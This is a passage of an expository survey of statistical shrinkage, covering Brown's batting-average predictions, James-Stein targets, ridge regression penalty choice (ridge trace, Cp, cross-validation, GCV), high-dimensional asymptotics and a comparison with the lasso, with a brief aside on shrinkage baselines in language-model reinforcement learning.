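Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, repeated the baseball test without choosing the players by hand. Lawrence Brown, who had earlier explained the role of three dimensions, used the first three months of the 2005 season to predict the remaining three. The estimates drew on all 567 major-league batters with at least 11 at-bats in the first half. Brown scored them on the 499 who also had at least 11 in the second half, and subtracted the error due to luck in the second half. The table gives what remains, relative to the error of using each player's first-half average:

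| Prediction | All batters | Nonpitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group mean | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| James-Stein | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |
| Empirical Bayes, normal prior | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| Empirical Bayes, any prior | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 |

The player's own average came last in every column. The order of the other methods is much less certain. In simulations, the differences between them had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.20, so another season could easily produce a different winner. (Brown's text describes James-Stein as much worse than the group mean for nonpitchers, but the table has it slightly ahead.)

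For all batters together, the normal-prior method, nearly the same one Efron and Morris had used for toxoplasmosis, did worse than the group mean. Brown blames two features of the data. Pitchers hit much worse than everyone else, with a mean of .153 against .255, so abilities do not follow a single normal distribution. Good hitters also get more at-bats. The method gives the most weight to players with many at-bats, whose averages lie close together, so it underestimates the overall spread and shrinks too much. The last method in the table estimates the shape of the prior from the data, and its estimate partly reflected the two groups.

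Separating the groups by hand reduces the error further. If every pitcher gets the pitchers' mean and everyone else gets the nonpitchers' mean, the combined error must lie between 0.127 and 0.378. This whole range is below every figure in the first column, even though the forecast ignores all differences between players of the same type.

How much a player's own record should count depends on how long it is. After one month, James-Stein had 22% of the error of the raw averages, and the overall mean had 25%. When Brown used five months to predict the last one, for nonpitchers only, the group mean had 95.5% of the error of the raw averages and James-Stein had 80.8%, still a much larger reduction than Tukey's figure. Brown estimates that a nonpitcher's own average would need about a season and a half of data to predict as well as the group mean, and a pitcher's more than three seasons. When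 the player's average and the group mean predict equally well, the signal and the noise have equal variances, and an estimate halfway between the two predictors would have about half the error of either.

All these predictions assume that a player's ability stays the same. Brown tested this by comparing the two halves of the season and found only slight signs of change, too small to identify any player whose ability had shifted.

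### Choosing the target

The James-Stein guarantee holds for any target the analyst fixes before seeing the data, but a bad target gives up most of the possible reduction in error. In the 1970 baseball data, zero on the converted scale corresponds to a batting average of .500, far above what any major-league player achieves. Shrinking toward it would have lowered the total error only from 17.56 to about 16.3. The estimated factor would have been 0.93, because all 18 players are so far from the target that the method would have counted the distance as signal.

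Zero is a good target when the effects being estimated are probably small, or when zero has a natural meaning, as in the toxoplasmosis scores. Theory can also supply a target. Efron and Morris used computer simulations to estimate how often Pearson's chi-square test rejects a true hypothesis at 17 different sample sizes. The test is supposed to do so 5% of the time, so they shrank the simulated rates toward 5%. The signal was stronger than in the baseball data, and partial shrinkage did much better than either no shrinkage or full shrinkage. The total squared error was 10.2 for the shrunken rates, compared with 18.9 for the raw rates and 23.4 for always answering 5%.

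If there is no natural value to shrink toward, the usual choice is the group mean. This raises the minimum number of quantities for the guarantee only from three to four, but the analyst has to decide who belongs to the group. A regression line gives each case its own target. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses the kidney function of 157 healthy volunteers, which declines with age. One 55-year-old scored −0.01, but the line predicts −1.46 at that age. If the noise variance is 1, the method keeps about 70% of the gap between them, and the estimate is −0.45. The line has two estimated coefficients, so the constant falls to k − 4.

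The same choice between an individual average and a group average arises when language models are trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program marks them right or wrong, and training favours the answers that did better than the average for that question. With only a few answers per question, that average is very noisy. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shrinks it toward the average for all the questions in the same training step, leaving out the answer under evaluation so that the updates stay unbiased. This lowered the variance of the updates by 11% to 67% in four experiments. Accuracy rose by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms on mathematics problems, and by 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles. *EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with different numbers of answers. With eight per question, average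 accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 65.5% with shrinkage and 54.3% without. With 32, where the individual averages are more reliable, it was 62.4% with shrinkage and 62.9% without. Chance may explain part of the first gap, since the unshrunk method scored 58.7% with only four answers. A better target helps here too. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier estimates of each question's difficulty to weight the results from other questions. With one answer per question, its estimates of the average reward had 69% less squared error than the plain average over all questions.

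## 1970 to 1983: ridge regression and the choice of penalty

Unlike the luck in different players' batting averages, the errors in estimated regression coefficients are usually related, because regressors that move together make it hard to tell their effects apart. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed a form of shrinkage for this problem. Arthur Hoerl, at the University of Delaware, and Robert Kennard, at the chemical company Du Pont, had in mind engineers who fit an equation to data from a process and then use it to control that process. Their method needs a penalty, λ, and much of the later work was about how to choose it.

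### Unstable coefficients

Suppose two standardised regressors have a correlation of 0.95 in a sample of 100 observations, and the noise variance σ² is 1. Because the regressors mostly rise and fall together, the data contain plenty of information about the effect of raising both, but very little about the effect of raising one while lowering the other.

The *principal directions* of a set of regressors are perpendicular combinations of them that are uncorrelated in the sample. Here they are the sum and the difference of the two regressors, each divided by √2, with sample variances of 1.95 and 0.05. The OLS coefficient in a direction with sample variance s has noise variance σ²/(ns), which is about 0.005 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference. The total expected squared error of the two coefficients is 0.205, about ten times the total for uncorrelated regressors.

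With p regressors, the total expected squared error of the OLS coefficients is (σ²/n)(1/s₁ + … + 1/sₚ), so a single direction in which the regressors barely vary can ruin the estimates. The squared length of the coefficient vector is too large by the same amount on average, just as Stein's vector of measurements was too long. Hoerl and Kennard write that, in practice, the coefficients come out too large in absolute value and some even have the wrong sign.

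Engineers had two ways to cope. They could treat the equation as a black box and warn users not to interpret its individual coefficients, a warning Hoerl and Kennard call "a useless caution in practice". Or they could drop regressors until the correlations disappeared, but then the equation omitted parts of the process that they could adjust.

### The ridge formula

Ridge regression chooses the coefficient vector b that minimises

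‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n,

where X is the table of regressor values and I is the identity matrix. (Hoerl and Kennard write k for nλ.) With λ = 0, this is OLS. A positive λ has the same effect on the matrix XᵀX/n as adding λ to the variance in every principal direction. In a direction with variance s, the ridge coefficient is therefore

s/(s + λ) times the OLS coefficient.

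Ridge regression keeps most of the OLS coefficient in directions where the regressors vary a lot and removes most of it where they barely vary. With λ = 0.05 in the example, it multiplies the coefficient by 0.975 for the sum of the two regressors and by 0.5 for their difference. If the true coefficients are 0.5 and 0.3, the expected squared error of the estimates falls from 0.205 with OLS to 0.060 with ridge.

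Ridge regression improves predictions less than it improves the coefficient estimates. On new data with the same correlation, the excess prediction error falls from 0.020 to 0.013. OLS already predicted fairly well because the difference between the two regressors hardly varies, so its effect is hard to estimate but errors in that estimate seldom matter for prediction. They would matter more if the regressors became less correlated.

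Hoerl and Kennard also describe the ridge solution geometrically, as the shortest of all coefficient vectors that fit the training data equally well. When regressors are highly correlated, an analyst can move far from the OLS solution with little loss of fit. Since the OLS vector tends to be too long, it makes sense to move in the direction that shortens it.

### Some positive penalty always helps

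The 1970 paper proves that for any regression of this kind there is a positive λ with a lower expected squared error than OLS. Let αⱼ be the true coefficient in principal direction j. The ridge estimate in that direction has variance (σ²/n)sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ)² and squared bias λ²αⱼ²/(sⱼ + λ)². Adding these up over all directions and differentiating with respect to λ gives

2 Σ sⱼ(λαⱼ² − σ²/n)/(sⱼ + λ)³.

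Every term is negative when λ is below σ²/(nα²), where α is the largest true coefficient, so the total error falls as λ rises from zero to this limit. A little shrinkage helps here for the same reason as with a single measurement.

In the example, the limit is about 0.03. This is conservative, since λ = 0.05 is above the limit and still reduced the error by 70%. The best penalty, about 0.23, would reduce the error to 0.028.

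The theorem is weaker than Stein's. The James-Stein rule beats the raw measurements whatever the true values are, but the range of helpful ridge penalties depends on the true coefficients, and any fixed penalty does worse than OLS if they are large enough. Hoerl and Kennard accepted that choosing a penalty implies some upper bound on the coefficients, but argued that such a bound always exists in practice. *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression* (Jensen and Ramirez, 2008) objects that a penalty proposed for a particular problem may fall outside the helpful range. One answer is to calculate the penalty from the data, as James and Stein did with their shrinkage factor. *Minimax Ridge Regression Estimation* (Casella, 1980) credits William Strawderman and Ronald Thisted with ridge estimators that dominate OLS.

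### Ridge regression as a prior

Ridge regression also has a Bayesian reading, which Hoerl and Kennard mention. Suppose the coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², independently of each other, and the noise is normal too. The average coefficient vector, given the data, is then the ridge estimate with

λ = σ²/(nτ²).

With this penalty, the factor s/(s + λ) equals τ²/(τ² + σ²/(ns)), which is again signal divided by signal plus noise. Ridge regression shrinks estimates most along the noisiest principal directions, as Efron and Morris shrank the noisiest city scores most in the El Salvador data.

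In *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, read to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1971, Lindley and Smith justified ridge regression by assuming that the coefficients are exchangeable. Coefficients are exchangeable if the analyst's beliefs about them would stay the same after swapping their labels. This assumption is hard to believe if one regressor is a temperature and another a weight in grams, since changing grams to kilograms would multiply the weight's coefficient by 1,000. Analysts therefore usually standardise the regressors first.

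The prior also gives every direction the same expected signal strength. Hoerl and Kennard considered a separate penalty for each direction, ideally σ²/(nαⱼ²). But an analyst would have to estimate each penalty from one noisy coefficient, which is also why no one can find the best factor for a single measurement. Hoerl and Kennard recommended one penalty for all directions, based on their experience.

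If the regressors are uncorrelated and standardised in the sample, every s equals 1 and ridge multiplies all the OLS coefficients by 1/(1 + λ). This is the common factor of the James-Stein problem. The best common factor is SNR/(SNR + γ), so the best penalty is

λ = γ/SNR = pσ²/(n‖β‖²).

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 and 100 observations, the best penalty λ is 0.5 for 5 regressors and 5 for 50 regressors. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio doubles the best λ, and so does doubling the number of regressors if the total signal stays the same.

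### Why training error always picks zero

The formula for the best penalty contains σ² and ‖β‖², which the analyst does not know. Training error is no guide, since it always favours OLS. For ridge regression it equals the training error of OLS plus

Σ sⱼ (λ/(sⱼ + λ))² bⱼ²,

where bⱼ is the OLS coefficient in direction j. Every term rises with λ, even if the regressors have nothing to do with the outcome.

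Hoerl and Kennard chose the penalty by judgement instead. They plotted all the coefficients against the penalty, in a graph they called the *ridge trace*, and looked for the point where the coefficients stopped changing much, had reasonable sizes and signs, and had not raised the training error too far. An experienced engineer may do this well, but two engineers can choose very different penalties from the same graph.

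### Optimism

Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, calls the gap between the error on new outcomes and the training error the *optimism* of a fit. For squared error it has a simple formula. Let yᵢ be a training outcome, ŷᵢ its fitted value and ỹᵢ a new outcome at the same regressor values. Expand the two squared errors, (ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)² and (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)². The squares of yᵢ and ỹᵢ have the same average, so they cancel in the difference, as does the square of ŷᵢ. Only the cross terms remain:

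E(ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = 2E[yᵢŷᵢ] − 2E[ỹᵢŷᵢ] = 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

The last step holds because ỹᵢ has the same mean as yᵢ but is independent of the fit. Optimism therefore measures how strongly each outcome pulls its own prediction toward itself.

For ridge regression the fitted values are ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ, and the covariance of yᵢ and ŷᵢ is σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of H. The diagonal entries add up to

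df = Σ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ),

the sum of the shrinkage factors. Averaging over the n observations gives

optimism = 2σ²·df/n.

Statisticians call df the *effective degrees of freedom*. OLS has df = p, and df falls toward zero as the penalty grows, so a ridge regression with 50 regressors can have the same optimism as an OLS regression with eight.

Efron's own example uses yes-or-no outcomes, for which the formula is more complicated. A two-parameter model that predicts success from distance misclassified 31% of a professional football player's 100 field goal attempts, and the estimated optimism was 1.2 percentage points. When Efron refitted the model to 20 of the kicks chosen at random, it misclassified 40%, and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points.

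This formula accounts for the first section's figures for OLS with 50 regressors, 100 observations and σ² = 1. The optimism is 2 × 50/100 = 1, which is the gap between the training error of (n − p)/n = 0.5 and the error of 1.5 on new outcomes at the same regressor values. If the regressor values are new as well, and normally distributed, Rosset and Tibshirani show that the error rises by a further

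(σ²p/n)(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) = 0.52,

which brings it to 2.02. OLS never predicts better at new regressor values than at the old ones. Ridge can, because with a heavy penalty its predictions vary less at new values, and Rosset and Tibshirani found that this sometimes outweighs the rest.

The next table adds ridge regression to this example, assuming that the regressors are uncorrelated in the sample and the SNR is 0.1.

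| Penalty λ | Effective degrees of freedom | Training error | Error on new outcomes, same regressor values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| 5 (the best penalty) | 8.3 | 0.92 | 1.083 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.04 | 1.092 |
| Infinite (zero predictor) | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Ranking the five fits by training error would put them almost exactly in the wrong order. A penalty four times too large raises prediction error very little, while one five times too small raises it a good deal more. As with a single weak measurement, even the best fit has only slightly lower error than always predicting zero.

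### Adding the optimism back

The obvious repair is to add an estimate of the optimism to the training error and choose the λ with the smallest total:

training error + 2σ̂²·df/n,

where σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance. Up to scaling, this is the criterion Cp, which Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, discussed mainly as a way to compare regressions on different subsets of the regressors, and extended to ridge regression.

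Colin Mallows tried the ridge version of the criterion on a data set with ten regressors that Hoerl and Kennard had analysed. They had concluded from the ridge trace that a penalty between 0.2 and 0.3 would "undoubtedly" bring the coefficients closer to the truth than OLS. The criterion favoured a value nearer 0.02. Both penalties may well beat OLS, but a tenfold disagreement about the same data is a good reason to choose the penalty with a numerical criterion.

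Mallows was wary of automatically choosing the subset with the lowest Cp. With uncorrelated regressors and a large sample, this rule keeps every coefficient estimated to be more than √2 standard errors from zero. If all the true coefficients are about 1.9 standard errors from zero, the rule has 65% more error than OLS with all the regressors, because it often drops coefficients that matter and tends to overestimate the ones it keeps. Shrinking all the OLS coefficients by the best common factor would reduce the error by 22%.

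Stein's unbiased risk estimate extends the same idea to methods that are not linear in the outcomes. If the noise is normal, Stein's lemma shows that the covariance of yᵢ and ŷᵢ equals σ² times the expected derivative of ŷᵢ with respect to yᵢ. An analyst can compute the derivative for any smooth method without knowing the true coefficients. For ridge regression the derivatives are the diagonal entries of H, so the risk estimate is Cp again. For the family of rules in the proof of Stein's theorem, minimising the estimated risk gives the James-Stein rule, whatever the data.

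### Cross-validation

Cp requires an estimate of σ². The usual one comes from the residuals of OLS, and it becomes unreliable when p is close to n and unavailable when p exceeds n. Cross-validation avoids the problem. In its leave-one-out form, the analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing outcome, and repeats this for every observation. For OLS and ridge regression this takes only one fit, because the error for the left-out observation is

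(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of H. An observation with a large hᵢ pulls the fit strongly toward itself, so its residual needs a larger correction.

Leave-one-out can fail badly, as Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, show with an extreme case. Suppose each regressor is nonzero for just one observation. The other observations then contain no information about its coefficient, the prediction for the missing outcome is always zero, and the cross-validation error is the same for every λ. Their remedy, *generalised cross-validation* (GCV), replaces each hᵢ by the average, df/n:

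GCV(λ) = training error/(1 − df/n)².

Craven and Wahba (1979), in *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions*, used the same method to decide how much to smooth a curve.

Golub and colleagues tested generalized cross-validation (GCV) on a severely ill-conditioned problem with 21 observations and 10 regressors. In the four runs with the least noise, GCV chose penalties whose error in the fitted values was within 10% of the minimum, while leave-one-out cross-validation chose penalties whose error was at least 48,000 times the minimum. They stress that this is one example. It also has hardly any noise, so the danger is too much shrinkage.

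If df is small compared with n, dividing by (1 − df/n)² is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 + 2df/n, so GCV and Cp almost agree. With many regressors they differ. For OLS with 50 regressors and 100 observations, Cp averages 1.5, which is the error at the old regressor values. GCV averages 0.5/0.25 = 2.0, close to the error of 2.02 at new values. GCV is therefore the better guide for forecasting at new regressor values, but it is less precise. Rosset and Tibshirani calculate that, at this ratio of regressors to observations, not knowing σ² makes the variance of such an error estimate about 16 times as large.

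With uncorrelated regressors, the penalty that minimises GCV can be worked out exactly. It corresponds to multiplying the OLS coefficients by

1 − pσ̂²/(n‖b‖²),

or by zero if this is negative, where b is the OLS coefficient vector and σ̂² comes from the OLS residuals. Each coefficient has noise variance σ²/n, so this is the positive-part James-Stein factor with p in place of p − 2. Minimising Cp leads to the same formula. Two decades of work on choosing the penalty had, in this simple case, arrived back at the rule from 1961.

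The rule also has the same difficulty with weak signals. In the example from the table, the factor is zero in about a quarter of samples, and GCV then selects the zero predictor, which ignores all 50 regressors. This mistake raises the error only slightly, from 1.083 for the best ridge fit to 1.10.

Early theory for GCV mostly covered cases with df small relative to n. Li derived GCV from Stein's risk estimate in *From Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimates to the Method of Generalized Cross Validation* and proved consistency results for ridge regression and other methods. Li (1986) then showed in *Asymptotic Optimality of C_L and Generalized Cross-Validation in Ridge Regression* that Cp chooses nearly the best penalty in large samples, but that GCV does so only when the principal directions differ enough in variance. A counterexample in the paper shows how GCV can fail otherwise.

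### Predictions that are too extreme

John Copas's *Regression, Prediction and Shrinkage* (1983) studied shrinkage by looking at a regression's predictions. If an analyst fits a regression by OLS, uses it to predict new outcomes, and plots the outcomes against the predictions, the slope of the line through the points is usually below one. Outcomes predicted to be 10 units above the mean are then, on average, less than 10 units above the mean.

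This is regression to the mean, and Stein's lemma gives its size. Take uncorrelated, standardised regressors in both the old data and the new. For a given OLS vector b, the slope is βᵀb/‖b‖². Since b is β plus normal noise with variance σ²/n in each coefficient, the slope averages

1 − (p − 2)(σ²/n) E[1/‖b‖²].

With three or more regressors, the slope is below one whatever the true coefficients are, and it equals the average James-Stein factor. Multiplying every prediction by an estimate of this slope corrects the exaggeration and reduces the expected error.

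With 50 regressors, 100 observations and an SNR of 0.1, the average slope is about 0.17. If the regressors are uncorrelated in the population but correlated in the sample, OLS is noisier and the slope is only about 0.09. Outcomes that OLS predicts to be 10 units above the mean will then be, on average, less than one unit above it.

Copas also warned that a regression needs more shrinkage than one would expect from its size when its regressors were chosen by stepwise selection, in which the analyst keeps only those that seem to matter. If five regressors are chosen from 50, the slope is closer to its expected value with all 50 regressors than with five, because the search through all 50 has already fitted noise.

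### Tuning for new data from the same distribution

Over the past two decades, limit theory in which p and n grow together has strengthened the theoretical case for GCV. Shinkyu (2026) reviews the main steps in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*. In 2022 Trevor Hastie and co-authors published a proof that GCV is uniformly consistent for uncorrelated regressors, even when p exceeds n. This means the largest gap between GCV and the true in-distribution error, over the whole range of penalties, goes to zero. Pratik Patil and co-authors had already extended the result to correlated regressors and fixed coefficients in 2021. Uniform consistency makes the penalty GCV picks as good as the best one in the limit, because its error can exceed the minimum by at most twice the largest gap.

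Those proofs assume a linear relation between regressors and outcome. Shinkyu allows a nonlinear part, provided its variance shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In simulations with 100 observations and between 10 and 4,000 regressors, ridge regression with GCV did about as well as with the best penalty. It also clearly beat the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The design favours ridge, since all the true coefficients are equal. The signal also has ten times the variance of the noise, so the simulations provide little evidence about weak signals.

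The proofs also assume independent observations, which rules out most time series. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, show that GCV misestimates prediction error when successive observations are correlated, and so can lead to the wrong penalty. They derive a corrected version that is exact in the limit if the noise and the regressors have the same pattern of correlation over time. The analyst has to know or estimate this pattern. If the two patterns differ, training error is no longer proportional to the error on new data, and no correction of this type can work unless the noise variance is known.

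Testing on held-out recent data understates the long-run error if the test period is too close to the training period. Atanasov and colleagues find that the error on a nearby test point is roughly 1 − ρ times the long-run error, where ρ is the share of the test point's variation that can be predicted from the training data. In one of their examples, correlations decay over about 100 time steps. Five steps after the training data end, ρ is about 0.9, so the test error would be only about a tenth of the long-run error.

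A recent alternative to cross-validation calculates the penalty directly. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, start from the error at the old regressor values and set its derivative with respect to λ to zero. In the notation used here, the result is

λ = (σ²/n) / (weighted average of the αⱼ²), with weights sⱼ²/(sⱼ + λ)³.

If the regressors are uncorrelated, the weights are equal and this reduces to pσ²/(n‖β‖²). Otherwise λ appears on both sides, so the method starts from a guess and recomputes the right-hand side with each new value until the value stops changing. Timmermans and Alvarez prove that this converges when the noise is small enough. The equation sometimes has more than one solution, but in their tests this made almost no difference to the error.

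In practice the method uses estimates of σ² and the coefficients from a preliminary ridge regression with a small penalty. The table shows some of the test results for 0.9 regressors per observation, a true coefficient vector of length 1, σ² = 1, and regressor variances spread evenly between zero and one. The entries are approximate medians of the error on new data, and the last row follows from the set-up.

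| Choice of penalty | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the test data | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Fixed-point method | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| pσ²/(n‖β‖²), with estimates inserted | 1.36 | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| Software default, λ = 1/n | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Zero predictor | 1.53 | 1.51 | 1.50 |

The fixed-point method did much better than the software default and, in the larger samples, clearly better than the simple formula. Timmermans and Alvarez describe its performance as near-optimal, which is generous for this design. At n = 500 its error was 1.47, of which 1 came from noise in the new outcomes. The remaining 0.47 is about 50% more than the 0.32 under the best penalty, and barely less than the 0.50 from always predicting zero. In another design, where the variances follow a bell-shaped curve, the method came closer to the best penalty, with an error of 1.23 compared with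 about 1.18. When there was very little noise, the simpler choices did better.

The weak point is the preliminary regression. At n = 500 its penalty is so small that the estimated coefficient vector has a length of about 4, although the true length is 1. The excess length is noise, but the method counts it as signal and selects a penalty of about 0.2, when the best is 0.9. A preliminary fit with more shrinkage would probably help. Timmermans and Alvarez did not include GCV in the comparison, although GCV also needs only one matrix decomposition to evaluate every penalty.

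## 2011 to 2025: many regressors with weak effects

Much of the early theory of ridge regression kept the number of regressors p fixed while the number of observations n grew. The estimates from every sensible method then converge to the true coefficients, and the choice between methods stops mattering. But forecasters often have hundreds of regressors and not many more observations. To describe their situation, theorists let p and n grow together and hold the ratio γ = p/n fixed. *Which Bridge Estimator Is the Best for Variable Selection?* (Wang, Weng and Maleki, 2017) traces this approach to Peter Huber in 1973. Under these *proportional asymptotics*, the estimation error never disappears, and the theory gives exact limits for it.

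### Least squares near its limit

Suppose the regressors have variance one and are uncorrelated in the population. A sample still contains chance correlations, so the sample variances s in the principal directions differ from one. In the limit, they range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², or from 0.0026 to 3.8 when γ = 0.9. The noise variance of an OLS coefficient in a principal direction is σ²/(ns), so in the worst directions it is about 380 times what it would be without the chance correlations.

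New data vary equally in all directions, so the excess error of OLS is the sum of these noise variances, which is σ²γ times the average of 1/s. That average tends to 1/(1 − γ), which gives

excess error of OLS = σ²γ/(1 − γ).

The OLS error is σ² for γ = 0.5, 9σ² for γ = 0.9 and 99σ² for γ = 0.99. The true coefficients do not appear in the formula, so it is the same whether the signal is strong or weak.

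Once p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the shortest one, and its excess error is σ²/(γ − 1) + ‖β‖²(γ − 1)/γ, where γ = p/n. As γ grows, the noise term falls but more of the signal is lost, because n observations can determine the coefficients in at most n directions.

### A common factor or a ridge penalty

Dicker (2011), in *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, compared ridge regression with shrinking all the OLS coefficients by a common factor, as James and Stein did. Dicker assumed normally distributed regressors and noise, and derived the excess error of each method at its best setting.

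Take uncorrelated regressors and σ² = 1, write S for ‖β‖², and let A = γ + (1 − γ)S. For γ below one, the limits are

scaled OLS: γS/A

ridge: [√(A² + 4γ²S) − A]/(2γ).

With the best ridge penalty, again λ = γ/SNR, the excess error equals σ²γ times the average of 1/(s + λ), which is the OLS formula with λ added to every sample variance. For γ = 0.9, the excess errors are:

| S | Best λ | OLS | Zero predictor | Scaled OLS | Ridge |
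|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

In the first row, any method that removes nearly all the noise also removes about 99% of the error, and the best common shrinkage factor is only 0.011. The type of shrinkage matters much more in the last row, where OLS and the zero predictor have about the same error, a common factor halves that error, and ridge cuts it to a quarter.

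Ridge does better because most of the noise lies in a few directions. The best common factor for S = 10 is 0.53, which removes almost half of every coefficient, including the well-measured ones. Ridge instead keeps 98% of the coefficient in the direction with the largest sample variance and 3% in the direction with the smallest.

Dicker proved that optimally tuned ridge is never worse than optimally scaled OLS, and that both always beat plain OLS. But his version of ridge uses the population covariance matrix of the regressors, and it matches ordinary ridge only when the regressors are standardised and uncorrelated. If the analyst substitutes the sample covariance matrix, Dicker's estimator becomes scaled OLS. He therefore suggests scaled OLS as a possible alternative when little is known about the covariance.

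Both methods need the SNR. For p below n, Dicker estimated it as the average squared outcome divided by the estimated noise variance, minus one. Using this estimate adds an error of order 1/√n. With 100 observations, 1/√n is 0.1, so at an SNR of 0.1 the guarantee is little help in judging whether the fitted rule predicts better than setting every coefficient to zero.

The errors of these methods depend on the coefficients only through the SNR. Ten large coefficients and 1,000 tiny ones produce the same error if their squares have the same sum. At a given SNR, scaled OLS and Dicker's ridge therefore predict no better or worse when most coefficients are zero.

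### One penalty for any covariance

Real regressors are correlated, often strongly. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, allowed almost any covariance matrix and assumed an isotropic signal, meaning that the coefficients are random with mean zero, equal variances and no correlation with each other. They proved that the best penalty for new data from the same distribution is still

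λ = γ/SNR = pσ²/(n‖β‖²),

whatever the covariance of the regressors.

The Bayesian interpretation of ridge regression explains why the best penalty does not depend on the covariance of the regressors. Under a normal prior, ridge with this penalty gives the posterior mean of the coefficients. A prediction is a weighted sum of the coefficients, and the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error of every such sum. The covariance determines which sums the forecaster will need most often, but the same estimate is best for all of them.

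In the tests by Timmermans and Alvarez, for example, the best penalty was 0.9, as the formula requires, even though the regressors had unequal variances. But the result does depend on isotropy, and the best penalty can be negative without it.

The covariance of the regressors does not affect the best penalty, but it affects the remaining error. Dobriban and Wager show that for weak signals the excess error is close to ‖β‖² times the average variance of the regressors, which is the error of the zero predictor. As the signal becomes strong, the excess error of the best ridge fit levels off at the OLS value of σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, grows in proportion to ‖β‖ if γ = 1, and grows in proportion to ‖β‖² if γ > 1. With uncorrelated regressors and γ = 2, ridge explains only half of the variance of new outcomes even when the sample is nearly noiseless.

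They also found a trade-off between predicting outcomes and estimating coefficients. For γ = 1 and σ² = 1, the product of the best ridge fit's total prediction error and the squared error of its coefficients is ‖β‖². When the regressors are strongly correlated, the outcome depends mostly on a few combinations of them, which makes it easier to predict but makes the separate coefficients harder to estimate. The formulas were accurate in simulations with as few as 20 observations.

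### Why the gain over zero is so small

At S = 0.1, the best ridge fit reduces the zero predictor's error by only 9%. The reason is easiest to see when the penalty is much larger than all the sample variances. The ridge coefficients are then close to cm, where c = 1/λ and m = Xᵀy/n. With standardised, uncorrelated regressors, each entry of m averages the true coefficient and, for a weak signal, has noise variance of about σ²/n. The excess error of cm minus that of the zero predictor is therefore about

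−2c‖β‖² + c²γσ².

This is lowest at c = ‖β‖²/(γσ²), which is the penalty γ/SNR again, and the gain over zero is

‖β‖⁴/(γσ²).

The gain falls with the square of the signal strength ‖β‖² because a weaker signal leaves ridge less to capture and requires heavier shrinkage of what it does capture. In the example, reducing S from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the exact gain 85 times smaller. The corresponding gain for scaled OLS is 1 − γ times the ridge gain, or a tenth of it at γ = 0.9.

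The same expression gives the loss from using the wrong penalty. Doubling the best penalty keeps three-quarters of the maximum gain over predicting zero, while halving it loses the whole gain. Quartering it makes the forecast worse than predicting zero by eight times the maximum gain. When the signal is weak and its strength is uncertain, shrinking too much is therefore much safer than shrinking too little.

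### The lasso

The main rival to ridge is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It minimises

‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ(|b₁| + … + |bₚ|).

If the regressors are standardised and uncorrelated in the sample, the lasso moves every OLS coefficient toward zero by λ/2 and sets those within λ/2 of zero to exactly zero. Ridge shrinks all the coefficients by the same proportion and sets none to zero. A third rule, *pretesting*, leaves coefficients unchanged if their magnitude is above some threshold and drops the rest. *The Risk of Machine Learning* (Abadie and Kasy, 2017) compares the three in a setting with many independent measurements.

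The table applies their definitions to two artificial cases. Coefficients are in units of the standard deviation of their noise, and errors are average squared errors per coefficient.

| Rule | Every true value is 0.3 or −0.3 | 2% of true values are 5, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0.090 | 0.500 |
| Ridge, best penalty | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Lasso, threshold 2 | 0.097 | 0.111 |
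| Pretest, threshold 3 | 0.127 | 0.057 |

When a few coefficients are large, selection predicts best by a clear margin. The large ones stand out from the noise, so the lasso and pretesting keep them and discard nearly everything else.

When all the coefficients are small, an estimate above the lasso's threshold is mostly noise. About 5.5% of the estimates exceed a threshold of 2, compared with 4.6% if every true value were zero. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the lasso's error to 0.0901, but the lasso then predicts almost the same as setting every coefficient to zero. Ridge does better because it keeps a fraction of every estimate, which lets it combine the small amount of information in each.

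### Shen and Xiu's theory of weak signals

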